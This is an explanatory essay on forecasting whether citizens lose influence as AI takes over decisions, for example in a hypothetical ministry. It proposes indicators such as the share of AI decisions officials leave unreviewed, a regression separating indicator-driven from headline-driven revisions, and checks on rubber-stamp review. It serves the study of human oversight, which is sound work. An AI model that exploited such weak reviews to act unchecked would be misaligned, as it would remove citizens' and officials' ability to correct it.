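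In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest two better methods. In reciprocal scoring, two teams of strong forecasters each try to predict the other's median, so they get feedback within days, even on a question about 2050. This is most useful for encouraging effort, because agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate: two teams that share a mistaken mood can predict each other perfectly. The other method is to choose a set of indicators whose values will be known within a few years. Each should be closely related to the long-run outcome but overlap as little as possible with the others.

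Some existing forecasts could indicate how much companies need people. The Forecasting Research Institute asks what share of new recruits at 15 large technology companies will have a year's experience or less. That share was 15% in 2019 and 2023 and has since fallen to 7%, and the median expert expects it to stay near that level until 2040. The institute also asks about leading AI companies' value per employee, which was $14.2 million in 2025. The median expert expects it to reach $20 million by the end of 2030.

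For the hypothetical ministry, a natural indicator is the share of decisions that AI makes without an official reviewing them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on the taxes citizens pay, so for the whole economy a natural indicator is labour's share of income.

Panellists should say in advance how each indicator would change their forecasts. Suppose a panellist sees a 30% chance that citizens will have lost most of their influence over the ministry by 2040. She says she would raise this to 50% if officials left more than half of all decisions unreviewed in 2030, and lower it to 20% if they didn't. Her answers are consistent if she thinks the first case has a one-in-three chance, since a third of 50% plus two-thirds of 20% is 30%. If officials do leave more than half unreviewed and she raises her forecast only to 35%, she has either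 reacted too little or learned something else that she should be able to name.

To find out whether a panel follows the indicators or the headlines, a researcher needs cases in which the two differ. Comparing countries helps, because large AI stories reach all of them while their ministries change at different speeds. For country $j$ in wave $t$, the regression is

$$R_{j,t} = a_t + b\,X_{j,t} + c\,N_{j,t} + u_{j,t}$$

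Here $R$ is the panel's average revision, $X$ is how far the latest indicator exceeded the panel's forecast, and $N$ is the amount of local news coverage. The intercept $a_t$ removes whatever moved the forecasts for every country equally. If the panel follows the indicators, $b$ will be positive, and its size should match what panellists said in advance. If prominent stories move the panel beyond what the indicators justify, $c$ will be positive too.

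For example, suppose the share of decisions that officials leave unreviewed is 5 percentage points higher than the panel predicted in country A and exactly as predicted in country B. After a wave of worldwide headlines, the panel raises its forecast of lost influence by 6 points for A and 4 points for B. The extra 2 points for A are a response to its indicator. The 4 points common to both may be excitement, but they may also be a sensible reaction, because A's experience is evidence about B's future. Surveying some panellists just before an official statistic comes out and the rest just after would help separate the effect of new data from that of headlines, since few statistics about benefit decisions make the news.

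A researcher who ignores the noise in an indicator can wrongly conclude that a panel updates too slowly. A rational panel should discount a noisy indicator, just as the forecaster in an erratic economy was right to give each year's growth figure a weight of only 30%. If real changes and measurement errors contribute equally to the indicator's surprises, the panel should react half as much as it would to a perfect indicator.

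A recession or a change in oil prices can also alter labour's share of income without changing anyone's influence. And if a few highly paid specialists replaced thousands of officials, labour's share might hardly fall, but far fewer people would have the influence that comes from being able to refuse an order.

The count of unreviewed decisions has a different problem, because the ministry can change what counts as a review. Suppose officials must approve every AI decision but have so many that they click "approve" after four seconds. The indicator would count every decision as reviewed. If a newspaper exposed the practice, a sensible panel would raise its forecast of lost influence, and the regression would wrongly attribute the rise to headlines. Panellists' written reasons would help a researcher spot the mistake. The ministry could also measure the quality of its reviews directly, by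 adding test cases with deliberately wrong AI recommendations and counting how many its officials reject.
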